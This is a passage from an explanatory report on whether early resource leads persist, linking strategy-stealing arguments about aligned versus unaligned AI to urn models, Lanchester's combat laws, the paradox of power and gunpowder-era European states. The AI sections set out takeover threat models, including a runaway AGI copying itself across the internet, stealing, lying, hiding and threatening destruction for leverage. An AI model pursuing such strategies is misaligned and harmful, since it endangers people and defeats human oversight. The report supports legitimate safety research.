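# Persistence of Resource Head Starts in Military and Economic History

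## Why the durability of early leads matters for AI

A resource head start is an early advantage in money, people, territory, industry or computing power over a rival that comes later or starts smaller. Empires, navies, steelmakers and software companies have all had head starts, and some kept them for generations while others lost them within weeks. Historians and economists have mostly studied these cases one at a time. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have recently become interested in how long head starts last in general and what ends them, because one of the more hopeful accounts of AI's future depends on the answer.

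In the hopeful scenario, developers first learn to build aligned AI, which pursues what its developers and users intend. Companies and governments put it to work, and it soon runs on most of the world's computing power and manages much of its money and infrastructure. Later, a careless or malicious laboratory produces an unaligned AI, a system of similar ability that pursues something else. It starts with, say, 1% of the world's resources. If early leads tend to persist, the unaligned AI remains a minor problem. If they tend to shrink, solving alignment once, in one place, isn't enough, and somebody has to do the much harder job of making sure that nobody anywhere ever builds an unaligned AI.

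### The strategy-stealing assumption

The best-known version of this hope is *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. He started from the same split, 1% for unaligned AI and 99% for humans, and asked whether humans could expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to go to things they like. His argument has four steps.

1. Divide the human side into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI.
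2. Assume that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of influence.
3. Then each of the 99 groups should do as well as the AI, and the hundred parties should end up with equal shares on average.
4. Ninety-nine of those hundred shares belong to humans.

Step 2 is the strategy-stealing assumption, a name that comes from the theory of board games. In many symmetrical games the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then follow the same winning plan. Christiano also specified "flexible" influence, meaning that its holders can decide later what to do with it. Humans need that flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants only paperclips already does.

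Strategies for making money are the easiest to copy. If an unaligned AI can make a fortune in some line of business, an aligned AI can go into the same business and earn the money instead. Strategies that rely on alliances are a little harder to copy. A group might prosper by dealing mainly with people who share its values, but another group can copy that only if its own values are at least as common, so a majority can copy a minority's strategy, but not the reverse.

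Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* gives a proof that supports the argument in an idealised setting, where players divide a fixed prize and the outcome depends on their actions but not their identities. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1. If it knows the opposing side's policy, it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation. It does this by forming k − 1 teams, each as large as the opposition, and having each team independently play the opposition's policy. By symmetry, every team expects the same share as the opposition, which can therefore expect at most 1/k. For example, a coalition of 99% of the players can expect at least 99% of the prize.

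Smaller majorities get a worse deal. The guarantee rises in steps, from a half to two thirds to three quarters, and a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition just short of two thirds of the players can't get more than half the prize. That matters for history, where few incumbents outweighed their rivals by anything like ninety-nine to one. Taylor also flagged a gap between the game and the world. In the game, copying an action means taking the same action. In life the best way to gain resources depends on where one stands, and it isn't obvious what copying would mean for somebody who stands elsewhere. (The game also ignores the possibility that size itself speeds up growth, which would favour the larger side.)

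A 99% share in expectation could mean a guaranteed 99%, or a 99% chance of everything and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people would feel differently about the two.

### Where copying breaks down

Christiano didn't think the assumption was strictly true. He listed eleven ways it could fail but concluded that it was still a good enough approximation to reason with. He thought the most important failure was that of alignment. If the only smart AIs anyone can build have the goal of making paperclips, then building one helps only people who want paperclips. The hopeful account therefore covers a fairly narrow situation, in which people have mostly solved alignment but someone still builds an unaligned system. If alignment fails everywhere, unaligned systems may hold the majority from the start.

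Several of the other failures arise because the two sides want different things. If an AI with 1% of resources spends everything on influencing the future, while humans spend a tenth of theirs and live on the rest, the AI ends up with roughly 10% of the influence instead of 1%. A faction with 1% could also threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The other 99% can't copy that strategy, because they would be threatening what they want to keep. Humans also need food, clean air and each other's company, which makes them vulnerable to threats, such as a plague, that don't affect software. Christiano noted that this asymmetry may also run the other way, since machines depend on a lot of complex infrastructure.

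Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, made a different point in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that an aligned AI that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes, including the common one of not understanding a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he had in mind an AI with an instruction like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", which leaves the AI to work out which resources are worth having. He conceded a related worry, that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

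The assumption is that the larger side has a matching strategy, but this doesn't imply that watching a rival and imitating it will work. If the rival's strategy is a surprise attack, imitation comes too late. The larger side would have to strike first, which requires knowing that it has an enemy, and a system with 1% of the world's resources has a strong reason to hide. Taylor pointed out that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and the 99% guarantee requires the large one to know what the small one is doing.

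Attack may also be easier than defence. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) examines whether aligned AI could protect the world against AI capable of taking it over. It starts from the premise that defenders must secure many weak spots while an attacker needs only one. Several imperfect layers of defence can cover each other's gaps, but the paper argues that layering stops helping if victory in a single domain, such as biological weapons, is enough for a takeover. The law also constrains defenders, since courts can punish the people who run a defensive AI if it breaks into other people's servers or pays helpers with stolen money. An AI police force could act only after the attacker had committed a crime, and only on its own territory. Defenders do have assets that an outlaw may lack, including money, staff, public credibility and the help of the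 authorities. The paper leaves the overall balance uncertain.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, is more pessimistic. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2022), he worried that one team might build one artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities) and lose control of it, after which it would copy itself around the internet. Byrnes thinks that even if well-behaved AIs were already at work, the runaway AGI would have advantages over them. It could steal, lie, and set off wars, pandemics or blackouts, and it wouldn't need to get agreement from humans with different beliefs and goals. Later that year, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* added that effective protection might require drastic measures that cautious people would never let their AI take.

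Wrecking a power grid takes far fewer resources than running one, and the side that owns the grid gains nothing by wrecking it. Much therefore depends on the smallest share of the world's resources that could support an attack the larger side couldn't survive. If that share is a tenth, a challenger with 1% must first grow tenfold, probably in view of a much larger side that can copy it or shut it down. Christiano himself noted that a majority can stop a minority without matching it move for move. If the share is a hundredth of 1%, owning the other 99% gives the larger side very little protection.

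Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks defenders can make it harder for a leader to overpower them. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which an unaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He estimates that better air could cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warning of infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. He is similarly hopeful about software, because developers could run a superhuman bug-finder on their code before releasing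 it. These are guesses about technology that is mostly not yet deployed, and Buterin calls his own argument speculative.

Buterin's conclusion is still awkward for the hopeful account, because he thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. He considers a single dominant AI dangerous even if its makers believe it is aligned, because nobody could correct it if they turned out to be wrong. A lasting lead would keep a bad incumbent in place as well as a good one.

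### History as evidence

People who expect an early lead to last tend to cite superpowers and industrial might, above all the Allied factories of the Second World War. Those who fear it won't cite Cortés in Mexico, guerrillas who outlasted great powers, or start-ups that ruined much bigger firms. These appeals to history are often only a sentence long. Otto and SammyDMartin, for instance, write that offence has often won historically, without naming a war. Christiano thinks the most obvious way that copying a rival's strategy has failed in the past is that values drift from one generation to the next. A sixteenth-century noble with very particular wishes for the future, for example, had no clear way to act on them. On this view, a lead can be lost even if no rival overcomes it, because the heirs want something else.

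In this report, the incumbent is the side with the larger share of resources when a contest begins, and the challenger is the side that starts with fewer resources or arrives later. Persistence means that the incumbent keeps or enlarges its share of resources or power over the period studied. A decisive innovation is a new weapon, method or product that lets the challenger win despite having fewer resources. Diffusion is the spread of an innovation to rivals, whether they copy it, buy it, get it by spying or invent it independently. A fast follower is an incumbent that lets others innovate first, then copies and outbuilds them. Strategy-stealing is in effect a bet that the aligned side can be a very good fast follower.

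Winning a contest falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. No state has ever had one. The level required also changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would let its owner dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since whoever dominates may have to withstand every later attack. An AI could destroy civilisation without ever having a decisive strategic advantage, if it perished as well.

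A siege in the 1450s and a price war between phone makers have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable:

1. How big was the lead?
2. What did the challenger bring?
3. How fast could others copy it?
4. Did the incumbent have time to respond?
5. Did the lead grow, hold or shrink?

Questions 3 and 4 can have quite different answers, even though they look similar. A challenger may win with a method that is easy to copy if the incumbent falls before it finishes copying the method.

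Famous cases can also mislead because people remember upsets for being surprising. Pizarro is well known, but hardly anyone could name the small expeditions that met a larger force and disappeared. A better guide is the base rate, which is how often challengers win across all comparable contests. If they win one time in fifty, five hundred contests yield about ten upsets, and someone who reads only about those ten will think that incumbents usually lose. But even a low base rate leaves a substantial risk if the incumbent has to win every time. At one in fifty, an incumbent that faces twenty independent challengers has about one chance in three of losing to at least one of them.

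## Models of when a lead grows, holds or shrinks

A side with 90% of the resources keeps that share only if it also takes 90% of the new ones. Its share grows if it takes 95% and shrinks if it takes 80%, even though at 80% it still gains four times as much as everyone else combined. Many of the models that sociologists, economists and mathematicians use to study leads rest mainly on an assumption about what share of new resources the leader takes. Models of fighting are more complicated because each side can also destroy or seize the other's resources.

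### Why success can breed success

The sociologist Robert Merton gave a well-known account of a self-reinforcing lead in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. When a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one gets most of the recognition. Merton named the pattern after a verse in Matthew's gospel, in which those who have get more and those who have not lose even what they have.

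Recognition brings scientists resources such as better facilities, which help them do the work that brings further honours. Merton also suspected a ratchet effect, in which scientists who reach a certain standing rarely fall much below it, although newcomers may still overtake them. This is a weak form of persistence, because a leader can keep everything it has while its share of the total shrinks.

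Economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models a similar process in markets. Customers choose one at a time between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it (economists call this increasing returns). Half of the customers naturally prefer one technology, half prefer the other, and they arrive in random order. Suppose a customer's own taste is worth ten points and every earlier adopter adds one point to a technology's value. While neither technology is more than ten adopters ahead, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead rises and falls at random. Eventually, by chance, one technology gets more than ten adopters ahead. From then on, even customers who prefer its rival choose the leader, and the market is locked in.

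Extra users can improve a technology. A track gauge, for example, is worth more to a railway if the lines it connects with use the same gauge, as the economic history article *Path Dependence* explains. Arthur concluded that the winner need not be the better technology, that nobody could predict it from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand, and that it would be hard to dislodge with ordinary taxes and subsidies. But his model has only two technologies, and neither ever becomes obsolete. A third product can still take over a locked-in market if it is better by more than the leader's accumulated advantage.

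### Urns

Drawing coloured balls from an urn can model a lead that grows, holds or shrinks. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) traces the simplest version to Eggenberger and Pólya in 1923. Suppose an urn starts with 9 red balls and 1 blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. The first ball drawn is red with probability 9/10, so the expected number of red balls after one draw is 9.9 out of 11, which is still 90%. The same calculation works for every later draw, so red's expected share stays at 90%.

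Red's actual share changes mostly in the early draws. A blue ball on the first draw cuts it from 90% to 82%, while a blue ball on the thousandth draw hardly changes it. Each run therefore settles at a stable share, but that share differs from run to run. Starting from 9 red and 1 blue, the probability that blue ends up with more than a fraction x of the balls is (1 − x)^9. Blue ends up with more than a quarter of the balls about 7.5% of the time and with a majority about 0.2% of the time.

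If the urn starts with 90 red and 10 blue balls, the expected share is the same, but the chance of a blue majority is about three in a billion billion. The safety of a lead therefore depends on more than the ratio. A lead that depends on a few large chance events is much less secure than an equal lead that depends on thousands of small ones.

Pólya's urn gives the same answer as the strategy-stealing argument because in both, a unit of resources grows no faster in a large pile than in a small one.

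A more general version of Pólya's urn makes the chance of drawing a colour proportional to (number of balls)^g, where g is the feedback strength. The original urn has g = 1, so if red leads 9 to 1, it takes the next ball 90% of the time. If g is 2, the odds from the same start are 81 to 1, and red takes the next ball 98.8% of the time. If g is a half, the odds are 3 to 1, and red takes it 75% of the time.

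*Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* shows that, in the long run, the shares drift towards half and half if g is below 1, whatever the starting numbers. If g is above 1, one colour eventually gets every new ball and ends up with nearly all of them. At g = 2, if blue starts behind by 9 to 1, it never gains another ball in about 89% of runs.

When feedback is strong, chance has little time to affect the outcome. Oliveira (2018) showed in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that if g is above 1 and one colour already holds more than half of the balls in a large urn, that colour's share will almost certainly never fall much below its starting value.

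One side can also gain a permanent lead when g is below 1. According to *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024), one colour eventually stays ahead for good whenever the sum of 1/f(n)² over all n is finite, where f(n) is the weight given to a colour with n balls. If f(n) = n^g, this happens when g is above a half. At g = 0.8, for example, one side ends up permanently ahead, but its margin shrinks towards zero as a share of the total. If g is a half or less, the lead keeps changing hands for ever.

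*A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) notes that real monopolies tend to be weaker than those in an urn model with strong feedback, and that several very large players often survive. The urn model also leaves out much of what happens in history. No balls are stolen or destroyed, no third colour enters partway through, both colours follow the same rule, and g never changes.

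### The gap equation

A simpler way to describe the same behaviour is to follow the gap between the two sides:

rate of change of the gap = λ × gap

Each year the gap changes by a fixed proportion, shrinking if λ is negative and widening if λ is positive.

Suppose an incumbent has 70% of an industry and a challenger has 30%, a gap of 40 percentage points. With λ at −0.1 a year the gap halves about every seven years, so the split is 60 to 40 after seven years and 55 to 45 after fourteen. Now suppose two firms start almost level, at 52% and 48%, and λ is +0.1. The gap of 4 points becomes 8 after seven years, 16 after fourteen and 32 after twenty-one, by which time the split is 66 to 34. (The equation has to break down eventually, since no gap can exceed 100 points.)

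A lead has to be measured as a share of the total. If two economies of 200 and 100 both grow by 3% a year, the gap in money between them also grows by 3% a year, but the larger economy's share of the total stays at two thirds.

λ is best thought of as a balance between forces. Reinvested profits and experience might widen a gap by 6% a year while diffusion closes it by 16%, which leaves λ at −0.1. The urn fits in here too. When the two colours are nearly level, each doubling of the number of balls multiplies the gap in shares by about 2^(g − 1). The gap therefore doubles if g is 2, stays put if g is 1, and shrinks by about 30% if g is a half.

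The equation's main simplification is a constant λ. In practice, λ can change sign when a rival learns to copy, and in hyperbolic growth, where a larger size speeds up growth, λ rises as the leader pulls away.

### Head starts handed out at random

Feedback is hard to measure from history alone, since a leader may stay ahead because of its lead or because of whatever produced that lead. Sociologists have separated these two causes by running the same contest several times or by giving randomly chosen contestants a lead.

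Salganik, Dodds and Watts's *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) reports the best-known experiment of the first type. Its 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website popular with teenagers, visited an online music market offering 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads, so any lead came from visitors' choices.

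In all eight worlds, success was less equal than among people who chose alone, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs, as measured by downloads among people who chose alone, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and Watts then tested false leads in *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants. They reversed the popularity ranking of songs, so that the least popular song appeared at the top with the most popular song's download count. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

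Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues tested the idea on real websites in 2014. Healy's *Success breeds success up to a point* (2014) describes their designs and results, and a later paper gives the petition figures.

| Website | Who took part | Head start for a random subset | Average later support without it | Average later support with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 unfunded projects | A donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
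| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 unrated reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Wikipedia | 521 of the most productive editors | An award | Fewer further awards | More further awards |
| Change.org (petitions) | 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

On Kickstarter, 70% of projects with a head start later attracted another donor, compared with 39% of the rest. The petition result could easily have been due to chance.

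Bigger head starts helped little more than small ones. In a further Kickstarter test, the researchers gave projects no donation, one donation worth 1% of the funding goal, or four such donations from separate donors. Other donors later gave to 32%, 74% and 87% of the projects respectively. The first donation made a large difference, but the gap between one and four donations was small enough that it could be due to chance.

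In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) gave each of 400 petitions of their own 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Petitions given more signatures attracted more signers, but it took about 150 signatures to attract one extra signer.

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, proposed a test of whether such leads last, which is the urn comparison in another form. A worse option keeps its lead only if newcomers pick it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 15% of people would naturally choose it, but by accident 95% of the early choosers did. If newcomers choose it at a rate halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them will pick it. Once there are as many newcomers as early choosers, its overall share has dropped to 75%. The next group chooses it less often still, and the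 lead gradually disappears.

Van de Rijt reanalysed six sets of experiments and found that later choices fell short of this threshold in all of them. In 15 of the 16 worlds across the two original music market experiments, popularity matched quality more closely in the second half of the downloads than in the first. After the song ranking was turned upside down, better songs gained on the worse ones that had been promoted over them. The Kickstarter projects with four donations were no more likely to reach their funding goals than the others. He also ran a new experiment until the results settled, and the better option ended up ahead in every trial.

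*The marginal majority effect* (2024) shows that a market can lock in to the worse option when the pull of a slight majority outweighs the difference in quality.

These experiments show that a lead in popularity alone usually has g below 1. They can't show much more, because more downloads don't make a song better. Van de Rijt deliberately excluded products that become more useful as more people use them, which are the ones Arthur had in mind. A country that uses its steel to build more steelworks is closer to Arthur's case, but researchers can't randomly assign steel industries to countries.

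### Patent races

Leads can also last because rivals give up. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues modeled two firms competing for one patent. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on how long it has been doing research, and neither firm can work faster. One firm could expect to profit from pursuing the patent alone, but if both keep going to the end, both expect to lose money.

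Under those conditions, a head start of a single day is enough to make a rival quit. The firm that started first will always be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against competition. Its rival can work out in advance that it will eventually have to quit, so it quits at once, even though it might have made the discovery first by luck.

A tiny head start is no longer decisive if the follower can leapfrog the leader and become the favourite. This can happen when research comes in stages, because a firm that is behind may still complete the first stage before the leader and force the leader out. It can also happen when each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, because the follower can speed up before the leader can react. With such a delay, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and the weaker one drops out only once the gap is wide. As the delay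 shrinks to nothing, the tiny head start becomes decisive again. Secrecy therefore helps whoever is behind, which is awkward for an incumbent that plans to be a fast follower.

The followers in this model care only about profit, so they stop pursuing a patent when they expect to lose money on it. A government facing the loss of its independence would probably keep competing.

### Numbers in battle

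Around the time of the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote down equations for a battle in which every soldier can aim at any enemy. Each side then loses men at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If B and R are the sizes of the blue and red forces, and b and r are the effectiveness of one blue and one red soldier,

rate of blue losses = r × R

rate of red losses = b × B

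It follows that b × B² − r × R² stays constant throughout the battle, and the side with the larger term wins. Fighting strength is therefore quality times the square of numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more men.

So a force outnumbered 3 to 1 needs 9 times the quality to break even. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) notes that at exactly 9 times, both sides dwindle to nothing, so the smaller force needs more than that to win. If the soldiers are equally good, 3,000 men will wipe out 1,000 and have about 2,830 left.

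The square law also explains why commanders try to fight an enemy piece by piece. An army of 2,000 loses to an equally good army of 3,000, but if it fights the 3,000 in three successive groups of 1,000, it beats all three and still has 1,000 men. *Lanchester combat models* recounts how Lanchester applied the model to Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar.

The square law fails when the larger side can't use all its men at once, as in a line of sword fights or a narrow pass. Lanchester's linear law then applies, and strength is quality times numbers rather than numbers squared, so a side outnumbered 3 to 1 needs only 3 times the quality to match its opponent. The linear law also covers gunners who shell an area without seeing their targets, because a bigger force in the same area gives them more to hit. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes a mixed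 case, the ambush, in which one side aims while the other fires blindly into the area where it thinks the enemy is. According to *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021), a few more soldiers can easily make up for poor ones under the square law but not under the linear law.

Lanchester also left out reinforcements, retreat, surrender, hunger and luck. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) adds luck to the model. The weaker side can win only if the two forces first become equal, after which each has about an even chance. The weaker side's chance of victory is therefore about half the chance that the forces ever become equal. This falls as the armies grow because luck has less effect on larger numbers, as in the urn model.

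The evidence from real battles is mixed. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a fit to American troop numbers at Iwo Jima in 1945 in which the square law accounts for 99.4% of the variation. The linear law accounts for 90.3%, so a decent fit is only weak evidence that a law is right. At Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, analysts found that none of the basic laws fit daily casualties well, and each side's kill rate changed as the battle went on. Battles with good records tend to be strings of small engagements, which the equations don't describe.

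### The paradox of power

Lanchester's armies fight with everything they have. Real countries and companies also have to produce things, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer noticed in 1991 that this can help the poorer side. Luke Heley's *The Paradox of Power* (2022) restates the model. Each side divides its resources between productive work and fighting. All the output goes into a common pool, and the fighting efforts F₁ and F₂ decide how the sides split it:

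side 1's share = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. A side that puts in twice its opponent's effort wins twice as much as the opponent if m is 1, and eight times as much if m is 3.

Suppose the richer side has 60 units of resources, the poorer has 40, a unit of work adds one unit to the pool, and m is 1. Moving a unit from work to fighting shrinks the pool by one and strengthens the mover's claim on the rest. These effects are the same for both sides, so each puts 25 units into fighting. The richer side then produces 35 and the poorer 15, and each receives 25, so the 60 to 40 lead in resources gives the richer side no lead in income.

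With a lead of 90 to 10, the poorer side doesn't have 25 units to spend and does best to put all 10 into fighting. The outcome then depends heavily on m.

| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side's spending on fighting, out of 90 | Poorer side's share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 44% |
| 1 | 22 | 32% |
| 2 | 22 | 17% |
| 3 | 21 | 10% |
| 4 | 19 | 7% |

In this example the poorer side gains ground whenever m is below about 3. The richer side could stop this by fighting harder, but most of the pool is its own output, so each extra unit of fighting mainly hurts the richer side. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox of power. They write in *The Paradox of Power* that the richer side gains on the poorer side only when conflict is decisive enough.

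For the 99 to 1 split that Christiano started from, with m at 1, the formula has the richer side spend 9 units on fighting and the poorer side spend its only unit, which leaves the poorer side with 10% of the pool. Christiano's rough estimate for humans who live on most of their resources was also 10%. If the richer side spent 50 units instead, it would hold the poorer side to about 2%, but its own income would drop from 81 to 48.

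Hirshleifer's model covers a single round in which nobody dies and all output is contested, including goods that a real owner could lock away. If the round were repeated, with each round's income becoming the next round's resources and m staying at 1, the poorer side's share of resources would rise from 1% to 10%, then to 32%, and would equal the richer side's in the third round. This happens only because the richer side considers only its current income. If it looked ahead, it would have good reason to devote far more to fighting in the first round, while the poorer side still had only one unit.

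## Gunpowder and the size of states, 1450–1700

In Hirshleifer's model, the richer side keeps its lead only if spending on war brings victory reliably enough. In medieval Europe it often didn't, because a minor lord with a good castle could wait behind his walls until a king's army ran out of food or money. From about 1450, cannon removed that protection. A new kind of fort restored it within two generations, but few could afford to build one, and by 1700 a state's chances in war depended heavily on how much tax it could raise. Gunpowder therefore helped large states at first, then some small ones, and then large ones again, or at least those that could collect their taxes.

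### Cannon against walls

Gunpowder weapons appeared in China in the 900s and reached Europe in the early 1300s. For about a century, European guns did little harm to thick stone. By 1453, when the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II besieged Constantinople, they could break the strongest walls in Christendom. The city's land walls were about a thousand years old, and no besieger had ever broken through them. Mehmed had perhaps 80,000 men against 7,000 or 8,000 defenders. He also had a Hungarian gunfounder named Orban, who had first offered his services to the Byzantine emperor but left because the emperor couldn't pay him. The city fell after 53 days. The cannon opened gaps in the walls, but the defenders kept filling them, and the Ottomans needed a mass assault to get in. In this case the new weapon went to the side that was already much larger, because that side could afford it.

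European guns then improved quickly. In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), the historian Tonio Andrade describes the "classic gun" of the late 1400s, which had a longer barrel than Chinese guns, weighed much less, was easier to load and fired iron balls. In 1494 Charles VIII of France took a train of such guns over the Alps to claim the kingdom of Naples. Fortresses that had once held out for a year could now fall within hours, as the economists Gennaioli and Voth note in *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015). The castle of Monte San Giovanni, which was said to have survived a seven-year siege, lasted about eight hours. Charles had Naples by February 1495, but most of Italy allied against him, and he lost the kingdom within about two years.

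Few barons or towns could pay for a siege train, so cannon mostly strengthened kings against their own subjects and large states against small neighbours. That advantage lasted only until defenders redesigned their walls.

### Forts that only the rich could build

Tall, thin walls were vulnerable to cannon. They were easy to hit, and when they collapsed the rubble formed a ramp for the attackers. Italian engineers replaced them with low, thick banks of earth faced with brick, which absorbed shot instead of cracking, and dug a wide ditch in front. They also built arrow-shaped platforms called bastions that jutted out from the corners. Gunners on each bastion could fire along the face of the next one, which left no sheltered spot at the foot of the wall. An attacker now had to surround the fortress, dig trenches towards it for weeks or months, and feed a large army in the meantime.

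With many such strongpoints in the way, winning a battle no longer gave the winner control of the country. Roger Boyle, a British soldier and statesman, complained in the 1670s that there were "20 sieges for one battell".

Forts could save a weaker side. During the Dutch revolt against Spain, the garrison of Ostend held out for more than three years, from 1601 to 1604. Spain had the largest forces in Europe when the revolt began, but it couldn't always pay them. The crown suspended payments to its creditors in 1575, and the next year its unpaid soldiers mutinied and sacked Antwerp, the richest city in the provinces they were meant to hold for Spain. The Dutch had fewer people, but they were wealthy and paid their troops.

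Poorer states found that forts could ruin them. The republic of Siena began a ring of bastions in the 1550s and spent so much on it that little was left for soldiers. The forts were still unfinished when its enemies arrived, and Siena lost its independence in 1555. Standing armies added to the bill, because firearms required regular drill and governments had to feed and house the men all year. Gennaioli and Voth give these estimates of soldiers and sailors, in thousands:

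| State | 1550 | 1700 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 163 | 63 | 126 |
| Ottoman Empire | 140 | 160 | 150 |
| England | 66 | 191 | 188 |
| France | 57 | 342 | 268 |
| Austria | 9 | 62 | 253 |

Spain and the Ottomans led in 1550, but by 1700 states that had improved their ability to tax had overtaken them. Between 1500 and 1780, the average English subject's annual tax bill rose from 1.5 to 15.5 days of an urban worker's wages, while the Ottoman figure fell from 1.7 to 1.5.

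### Did the richer side win?

Gennaioli and Voth explain this divergence with a model closely related to Hirshleifer's. Two rulers spend their tax revenue on armies and may go to war, and the winner takes both countries' future revenue. Suppose one ruler collects 2 units in taxes and the other 1.

- If money has no effect on who wins, each has an even chance of ending up with all 3 units, which is worth 1.5 on average. The poorer ruler gains by attacking.
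- If the chance of winning is proportional to revenue, the richer ruler expects 2 and the poorer 1, which is what they had already.
- If the odds follow the square of revenue, they are 4 to 1. The richer ruler expects 2.4 and is now the one with a reason to attack.

War also destroys some revenue in the model, which makes both rulers a little more cautious. It still moves resources from rich to poor when money matters little, and from poor to rich when money matters a lot. In the terms of the urn model, feedback strength rises from below 1 to above 1 as money matters more.

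The rulers also choose how far to centralise their tax systems, which is harder in a divided country, where nobles, cities and provinces defend old privileges. Once money becomes important, the ruler of a cohesive country invests, while the ruler of a divided one may give up because catching up is not worth the effort. Spain taxed Castile heavily but failed to extend the burden to its other territories. In Poland, the assembly of nobles could pass reforms only unanimously. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 and 5% in 1780, and by the end of the eighteenth century its neighbours had divided up the whole country.

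To test whether money really became more important, Gennaioli and Voth collected the battles fought on European soil from 1500 to 1780. They left out sieges, civil wars and peasant revolts, which left 374 battles, 80 of them at sea. They then matched each side with the closest available figure for its tax revenue. (The paper isn't consistent about whether this means total revenue or revenue per head.)

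Before 1650 the richer side won less than half of its battles, and a bigger advantage in revenue didn't improve its chances. After 1650 it won more often and was up to three times as likely to win as its opponent. In an early tally of these battles, the richer side won 14 of 57 (25%) before 1650 and 185 of 313 (59%) after. Some of the battles it didn't win were draws.

The statistical evidence for this striking change is weaker than it looks. Gennaioli and Voth ran a regression that also accounts for population, allies and whether the battle was at sea, but only 38 battles from before 1650 had enough data to be included. The estimated effect of revenue was about 40% larger after 1650, but this difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, and even the later effect is statistically significant only by a loose standard. So there is fairly good evidence that richer states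 won more often after 1650, but only weak evidence that each extra unit of revenue mattered more.

Leaving out sieges is a bigger problem. If Boyle was even roughly right, the data cover a small part of the fighting and miss the part where money should have mattered most.

Revenue may also be a proxy for something else, such as competent government. Broadstreet's *The Budgetary Origins of Fiscal Military Prowess* reports that, in an analysis of wars between European states, an advantage in credible state budgets would have raised a coalition's chance of winning from 50% to nearly 80%. Extending the vote had no similar effect. A government that keeps honest accounts can probably also supply an army properly, which would make its tax revenue partly a sign of its strength rather than a cause of it. Gennaioli and Voth claim only that the patterns fit their theory, not that they have isolated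 a cause.

A winning state could use its gains to pay for further wars. Prussia took Silesia from Austria in 1740 and more than doubled the tax collected there. During the Seven Years War, Frederick the Great extracted enough from occupied territories to cover between a third and a half of the war's cost.

### A tournament between kings

No European state kept a lead in weapons for long, but Europe as a whole pulled away from most of the world. In *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman (2011) used the price of guns to show how early this began. He reasoned that if gunmakers compete with one another, and guns get cheaper relative to the labour, metal and wood used to make them, the gunmakers must be producing more from the same inputs.

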